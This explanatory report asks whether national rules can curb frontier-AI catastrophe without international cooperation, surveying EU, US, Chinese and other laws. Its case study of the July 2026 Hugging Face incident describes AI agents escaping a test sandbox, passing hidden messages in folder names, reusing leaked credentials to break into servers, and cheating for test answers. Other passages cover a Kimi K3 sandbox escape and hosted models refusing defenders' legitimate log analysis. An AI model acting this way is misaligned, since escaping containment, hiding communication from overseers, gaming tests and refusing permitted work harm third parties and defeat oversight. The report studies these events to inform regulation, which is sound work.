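# Can government regulation of frontier AI be effective without international cooperation?

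## What would count as effective regulation of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating a computer. Training one takes very large datasets and a great deal of computing power. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain.

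Few organisations can pay that, and most of those that can are in the United States or China. American developers produced 64.5% of the "notable" AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%, according to a count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) used a different measure and put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The two findings need not conflict, since a small difference in score can take months to close.

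National regulation means binding rules that one jurisdiction makes and enforces, counting the European Union as one jurisdiction. It does not include voluntary promises by companies, even when a government has asked for them.

### The routes to catastrophe

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass casualties, the collapse of critical systems or a lasting loss of human control over AI. The most straightforward route to one is misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon or to attack the computers behind a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

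Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them in time. It does not require a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this, but found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. Their evidence stops at December 2025, and the field changes quickly, so their findings may be out of date.

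The remaining route is through relations between states. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the United States and China as competing for a strategic advantage that no rival could match. A government that believes this has reason to hurry, and perhaps reason to attack a rival that seems about to win. Haste does most of its damage through accidents and misuse, because it leaves less time for testing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race, in which rivals deploy a dangerous technology early even though the expected value of doing so is negative. In that model, a higher chance of catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which they rush.

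### Three tests of a national rule

People who call a rule "effective" may have quite different things in mind. Three questions separate them:

1. Does the rule change what the developers under it do?
2. Does it lower the risk to that country's own people?
3. Does it lower the risk worldwide?

A rule can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a country requires every developer on its territory to test new models for help with biological weapons, and to withhold those that fail. If the developers were already doing this, the law would change little. This is possible, since 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, mostly without any legal duty to do so. Such a law changes the behavior of companies that would otherwise have skipped the tests, or dropped them once they became expensive.

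Suppose a rule does change conduct, and a developer withholds a dangerous model at home but sells it abroad. Domestic criminals lose a tool, but someone overseas can still use the model to make a pathogen that arrives by aeroplane, so the gain in safety at home is smaller than it looks. Worldwide, there may be no gain, or the rule may do harm if developers respond by moving to a laxer country, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) call "regulatory flight" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

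The three questions also require different evidence. An inspector can observe conduct, but claims about risk, at home or worldwide, have to be inferred from conduct through several steps, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of an event that has never happened. Much of the disagreement about national regulation is about the later steps, which link conduct to its consequences.

### Costs at home, benefits everywhere

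An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Frontier AI produces externalities across borders, since developers in one country deploy their systems in many others and the harm may occur in any of them. Safety measures produce beneficial externalities in the same way. A country that slows its developers down bears the whole burden of doing so, while much of the protection goes to people in other countries.

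A small country that would suffer a tenth of the worldwide damage from an accident has reason, if it considers only its own interests, to spend at most a tenth of what prevention is worth to the world. Each country then leaves the work to others and too little gets done, a problem economists call free-riding. A state can solve this problem within its borders by taxing and regulating. The economist Scott Barrett stresses in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that no such authority exists between countries.

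A large country may stand to lose so much in a catastrophe that self-interest alone gives it reason to work on prevention, even if other countries benefit without contributing. Blomquist and colleagues make this point about the great powers, but add that uncoordinated moves by those powers can contribute to a race.

### How countries' efforts combine

How much one country can do alone depends on how its effort combines with other countries' efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had nearly always assumed that a group's total protection is the sum of what its members provide, when it could also be the smallest or the largest single contribution. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the strength of a wall to which all the builders add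 (total effort), on the height of the wall at its lowest point (weakest link), or, where there are several walls, on the highest one (single best effort).

The total-effort model, in which safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, fits risks that accumulate. If each frontier developer has some chance of a disastrous accident, every developer that takes more care lowers the worldwide chance a little, whatever the others do. But developers can free-ride on each other's care. In Varian's two-party model, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work, the other does none, and their total effort is still less than would be best for the two together.

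The release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is close to a weakest-link problem. Once one developer anywhere has published a model that can give serious help with a biological weapon, nobody can recall it, and the safeguards on every other company's models protect much less. That developer need not be a leading one. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

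Countries are less tempted to shirk when the weakest effort determines everyone's protection, because a country that slackens immediately reduces its own. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free-riding under this rule and the most when only the single best effort counts. But every country must be able to do its part as well as willing. Barrett gives the example of smallpox eradication, which by the estimates he cites saved the world about $1.35 billion a year for roughly $100 million in total international assistance, yet nearly failed for lack of money. In Varian's model, adding contributors makes a system more reliable when efforts add up but less reliable when the weakest effort decides, which is a reason to worry as more developers approach the frontier.

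Safety research can depend on a single best effort, which is how AI Impacts (2016) classed the technical problem of safe AI. If one laboratory finds a dependable way to verify that a model will stay under control, all developers can use it, so one rich country could pay for all of the research. But the method protects nobody until developers adopt it, and adoption depends on total effort or on the weakest link. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research also makes models more capable, so governments may not want to share it with a rival.

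Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?* (2007), adds the category of mutual restraint, which matters for AI. Countries provide this kind of good by not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts put avoiding a race for superintelligence in the same category.

### A worked example with two countries

Suppose, using invented numbers, that countries A and B each independently have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the worldwide risk is 19%. Now suppose that strict regulation cuts a country's own risk to 2%.

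| | Risk from A | Risk from B | Worldwide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither regulates | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Only A regulates | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Both regulate | 2% | 2% | about 4% |

Acting alone, A removes 7.2 of the 19 percentage points, nearly half of what the two could remove together. This large benefit extends to A's own citizens, since a global catastrophe would reach them wherever it began. But A cannot get the total below 10% by any domestic measure, even closing its whole AI industry. Both sides of the argument about national regulation can find support in this table.

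This result depends heavily on the two countries' risks being independent. Developers in different countries use similar methods and copy one another, so the same hidden flaw might cause disaster in either place. In the extreme case, B's systems fail in every situation where A's would. The worldwide risk is then the higher of the two countries' risks, not their sum, so it is 10% both before and after A's reform.

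The table also assumes that B's risk stays fixed when A changes course, but B may react. If B cuts corners to overtake A and its own risk rises above about 17.3%, the world ends up more dangerous than if A had done nothing. B could just as well slow down because it faces less pressure. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their pace, where the danger to both depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or hold back, and when the hazard is high, holding back is the only equilibrium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds nearly the opposite, that more danger leads to more rushing. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether B would speed up or slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also modelled profit-maximising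 firms, and say only that their results might carry over to the United States and China.

### What "without international cooperation" leaves out

Governments can cooperate a little or a lot, and the phrase means something different for each degree. From weakest to strongest:

- Incident warnings: governments tell one another when a system has behaved dangerously or someone has misused it. Without them a regulator may learn of a near miss abroad only when it happens again at home. Barrett recalls how Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, at a time when international rules obliged states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.
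- Shared tests: governments run evaluations together or exchange the results. Without them each has its own evidence about what a model can do, and can dismiss a rival's.
- Common standards: governments ask the same things of their developers. Without them companies face conflicting demands and have somewhere laxer to go.
- Binding limits with verification: governments agree on what nobody may build or deploy, and let others check. Without these, restraint rests on each country's own judgement of its interests.

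Air traffic control standards need little enforcement, because a pilot who ignores them is the first to suffer. But an AI developer may gain by skipping an expensive safety test, so even this middling form of cooperation needs some enforcement. Chatham House considers binding limits politically untenable at present, because the US government sees no reason to constrain by treaty an industry it could regulate at home, and the Chinese government cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. Price may matter as much as trust. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) observed that the chemicals banned by the ozone treaty had cheap substitutes, while substitutes for fossil fuels were costly. A limit that takes away a country's lead in AI looks more like the fossil-fuel case.

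Countries already cooperate to some extent. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including China but not the United States, nominated members of the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues.

More international cooperation would have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list the loss of national sovereignty, long negotiations between countries that want different things, less room to fit rules to local conditions, and fewer regulatory experiments. The loss of experiments deserves more attention than it usually gets, because nobody yet knows which rules for frontier AI work, and if every country adopts the same one there is nothing to compare it with. A poor standard can also outlive its usefulness, and Barrett cites the argument that the QWERTY keyboard has done so. Talks that need everyone's consent tend to settle on whatever the least willing member will accept, and Chatham House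 warns of this at the United Nations. Blomquist and colleagues note that negotiating a treaty about a safety measure may waste time if developers or a single government can put it in place themselves.

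## What do national rules require of frontier developers today?

Most of the binding rules written for frontier AI require developers to test their models, report serious incidents and write down how they will manage severe risks. The European Union and California already have such rules, and New York's take effect in January 2027. China regulates the services that companies offer to the public, while the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI.

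### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a limit known as a compute threshold. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards as a malicious user would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious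 incidents and protect the model from theft.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a developer must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing each new model, it sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and it normally has to bring in outside evaluators. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model, within five. Signatories also promise to continue developing or releasing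 a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company proposes its own definition of "acceptable", so the strictness of this promise depends heavily on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge those definitions.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these provisions by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is itself an offence, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Whether to use these powers against American companies is a political decision.

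The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, kept the original dates for the duties on general-purpose models and for the power to fine their providers. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive settings such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. People often describe the Omnibus as a postponement of the AI Act, a description that Legal 500 calls incomplete and that is mostly wrong for frontier models. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to carry out inspections and impose recurring penalty payments.

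It is harder for the EU to regulate a model that its developer uses only internally, because the Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. The Code's risk assessments begin during development, but only for models the company intends to sell.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Senator Scott Wiener's office described it in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* as the first American law to require transparency about safety plans for the most advanced models. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have the full duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model.

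The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

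SB 53 also covers internal use, which most other rules neglect. Large developers must send the same office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This matters because a model can escape control, or a spy can steal it, before the developer releases it.

The two thresholds produce different results for the same company. Suppose a developer with revenue of $200 million trains a model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. In the EU, the model is classed as carrying systemic risk, and the developer must meet all the duties that follow. California's law does not apply to the developer. If it used slightly more than twice as many operations, it would have to report incidents to California and meet some basic transparency requirements, but it still would not need a safety framework.

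The main weakness of SB 53 is that developers set their own standard. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, but the law does not specify how safe a model has to be, so a company with a vague framework is less exposed to penalties than one with a demanding framework. The maximum penalty is also small for companies of this size. The EU's ceiling for a developer with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million.

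New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations with the governor, it resembles California's law and has the same thresholds, but developers get only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiators removed that prohibition.

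Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a law on the largest models, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke in its favour. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that OpenAI wants Congress to build on such state laws. Doing so would at least give the companies one set of rules instead of several.

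### The federal government's orders

President Trump's administration has tried to remove state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress can pass a statute that overrides, or preempts, one. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework set out what it wanted Congress to enact by the end of the year. The framework itself imposes no duties and preempts nothing, as the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* points out.

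Pressure can weaken a state AI law even without a court ruling. Colorado's broad 2024 AI law was aimed at uses such as hiring, not at frontier models. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these events and a July proposal by the Federal Trade Commission to treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules.

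In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers voluntarily give the government their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. Security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), use classified tests to choose the models.

The administration took much stronger action in the same month, imposing export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public and asking OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 family to vetted partners. By the end of June it had rescinded the controls but reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). So the US government can take a frontier model off the market without any new AI law. But developers cannot prepare for tests if they haven't seen the criteria, and in August five senators complained about opaque standards and unpredictable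 oversight in a letter that Senator Mark Warner's office published (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that each company developing frontier models should have:

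1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and the danger that a model hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
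4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

As written, the accord covers more of the training process than most statutes do. But the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, supervising agency or certification, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't name an auditor or a testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. A company could keep its promise by choosing a lenient auditor and an easy test.

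If a signatory wrote the outside audit it promised into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, skipping the audit would become a violation that the state's attorney general could pursue. But companies don't have to include the audit in their frameworks.

### Congress after the midterms

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The bill, which Warner supports with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department. It would also require developers to share new models with the government before public release, according to Grube (2026) in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight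 As Tech Goes Rogue*.

An earlier Warner bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for companies that fail to comply. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the developer would not need approval or have to fix anything. It could therefore lawfully release a model that the NSA had just found to be dangerous.

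The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would require frontier developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. One kind is unauthorised access to a model. Requiring reports before harm occurs would give a regulator a chance to prevent it.

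The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). No current AI statute gives any American official this power.

In exchange, the bill as introduced would stop states from adding their own duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is most of what California and New York require. The November elections, in which Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, changed the bargaining, and Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her version also adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with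 little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Any bill must then get past the president. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this to favour light rules. The threshold for overriding a veto supports this view. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans. A strong federal law before 2029 therefore looks unlikely unless Trump changes his mind, perhaps in response to an AI accident.

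### China

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023. They apply when a company offers such a service to the public in mainland China, whatever the model's size. Some providers must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch, they must police content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. This gives China an earlier and firmer check on models than the United States has. But much of the scrutiny concerns political content, and a model that passes it might still help someone make a pathogen.

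The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, is much closer to Western concerns about loss of control. It covers the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators or breaking out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. It is only guidance, and it does not give outside evaluators a right of access.

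Zhao also points out that the Interim Measures may not cover open-weight models, because publishing one may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. This is a large gap, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain has no statute for frontier models, but its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. It identifies these systems by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations together with other criteria. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but has no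 penalties.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Reach | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Models for the EU market; the Code covers risk assessment during development | AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; market restrictions |
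| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Release, plus reports on risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds as California | Much as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
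| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified capability tests | Before release | Federal security agencies | None |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signing; no compute threshold | Training and deployment | Company teams, an auditor the company chooses, its board | None |
| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI service for the public in mainland China; no compute threshold | Mainly release, with inspection of training data and algorithms | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Suspension of service; penalties under other laws |
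| China's Framework 3.0 (guidance) | None | Training and deployment | Nobody with enforceable access | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations plus other criteria | The system's whole life | Science ministry | Up to 30 million won |

### What no jurisdiction requires

None of these rules limits the pace of development. No law caps the computing power used for a training run, sets a minimum interval between models, or requires developers to pause when safeguards lag behind capabilities. The EU comes closest, since signatories of its Code have promised not to proceed when risks are unacceptable and the Commission can restrict a model. But both provisions address the dangers of a particular model, and neither prevents a company from starting on a more powerful one.

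Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development. He proposed evaluators working inside the laboratories with continuing access to training, and checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. Neither American nor Chinese rules provide for such evaluators, Zhao told The Indian Express. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further that month and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, but had not introduced it when WLRN listed the pending proposals. Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

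The California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws do not require companies to pace development until safety research catches up. The lawmakers behind those laws jointly called on the leading companies to make an independently verified agreement to do so, in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

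## Which catastrophic risks can one country reduce on its own?

National law works best on dangers that begin inside the country. Inspectors and courts have authority over domestic laboratories that have accidents and companies that sell access to their models, but they can't recall a model that someone in another country has published for download. A government mostly has to deal with foreign dangers by protecting the likely targets.

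### Accidents inside a domestic company: the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most details come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

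The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. But they could install software through Artifactory, a shared service that was connected to the internet.

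The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate were communicating through Artifactory. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. Security staff closed the flaws they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July.

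The next day, agents found another way out and rebuilt the message board by hiding messages in folder names. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online and posted them for the others. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. The swarm had about 700 agents, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

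The agents were looking for test answers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but some had read online that the grading software also checked the method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

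Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected the two events a day later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. The agents also took over software belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it to launch further attacks.

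This was far from a catastrophe, but no human directed the attack, and the company responsible was in San Francisco, fully subject to American law. The most useful rule a regulator could have imposed is that companies must stop a test when agents get out of their sandbox. If OpenAI had stopped on 27 June and waited until it understood the message board, the July attack would probably not have happened.

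A regulator could also have required stricter isolation. After the attack, OpenAI blocked outbound network access from the test environment, at least initially, and removed Artifactory from it. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Requiring those protections during tests would make the tests less informative, though, because they are meant to show what a model can do without such protections.

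California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes this kind of safety evaluation, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A wider definition would not have been enough, because the law's 15-day deadline, counted from the alarm on 27 June, would have fallen on 12 July, the day after agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, early enough for a regulator to step in.

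OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that its poorly secured testing was a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the hack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests.

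A regulator can act only on incidents it hears about. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). Requiring companies to report incidents therefore does little good unless they must also monitor their agents.

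### Misuse of models that domestic companies host

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what, as Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*. A government can therefore control access by regulating the developer. It could require identity checks, or reserve the most dangerous abilities for approved users. Some companies already restrict access this way. Anthropic offers its Mythos model, which is especially good at finding security flaws, only to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

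National rules on hosted models also protect people in other countries, because a user in Brazil depends on the same provider as one in Texas. This makes hosted models one of the better cases for national regulation, at least for the country where the developers are based.

Access rules can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack code. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders need nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes", not an application process (Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026)). A regulator could reduce much of this problem by requiring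 developers to approve hospitals, power companies and security firms for access before an emergency.

Access rules also become less useful as open-weight models catch up with hosted ones, because criminals who can't get help from a hosted model can use an open-weight one instead.

### Misuse of open-weight models from abroad

A government can ban domestic companies from offering a foreign open-weight model, but this does not stop an attacker overseas who has already downloaded it. A ban would also have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate the attack.

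Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. British and American government testers also measured the gap by having models carry out a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, had completed 11. The later steps are harder, so the gap in ability between K3 and the American models is larger than the gap in steps. But the testers judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block such work.

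Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web put the previous model's score at 33%, so even the filtered model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. Moonshot planned to publish the new model's weights by 4 November.

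Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". It could still publish better and better hacking models as long as closed models stay ahead. Still, no American regulator could have imposed this restraint, whereas the Chinese government could impose one. In October it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover published weights, they could reduce this danger more than any American or EU law.

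Attackers already use open-weight models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which shut down services or breached systems. The attackers combine automated tools, originally designed to test network defences, with either cheap open-weight models or access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers (Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*). Stricter customer checks by American companies could reduce illegal resale but would not affect the open-weight models.

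The rise in AI-driven attacks coincided with the appearance of free hacking tools such as Artex and Cairn, so better models may not be the only cause. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes attackers finding weak passwords and badly protected systems much faster than before, rather than relying on new kinds of flaw. This is fairly good news for national policy, because a government can make organisations in its own country fix these weaknesses.

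### Loss of control in another country

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a laboratory in Shanghai, no American official could have ordered the laboratory to stop its tests or keep its records. Hugging Face might also never have learned who was responsible. It did not know which model was behind the attack when it announced the incident, and it found out only because OpenAI contacted it and the two companies compared stolen credentials.

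KQED notes that Chinese developers have not disclosed any similar events, though some may have happened. In September the United States proposed a system for the U.S. and Chinese governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but neither country can create such a system through domestic law alone.

A country controls how people use foreign models on its territory. During a cybersecurity test in Britain, Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox and reached the internet by exploiting a configuration mistake, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). British law could require better containment from anyone who runs such tests in Britain, whoever built the model.

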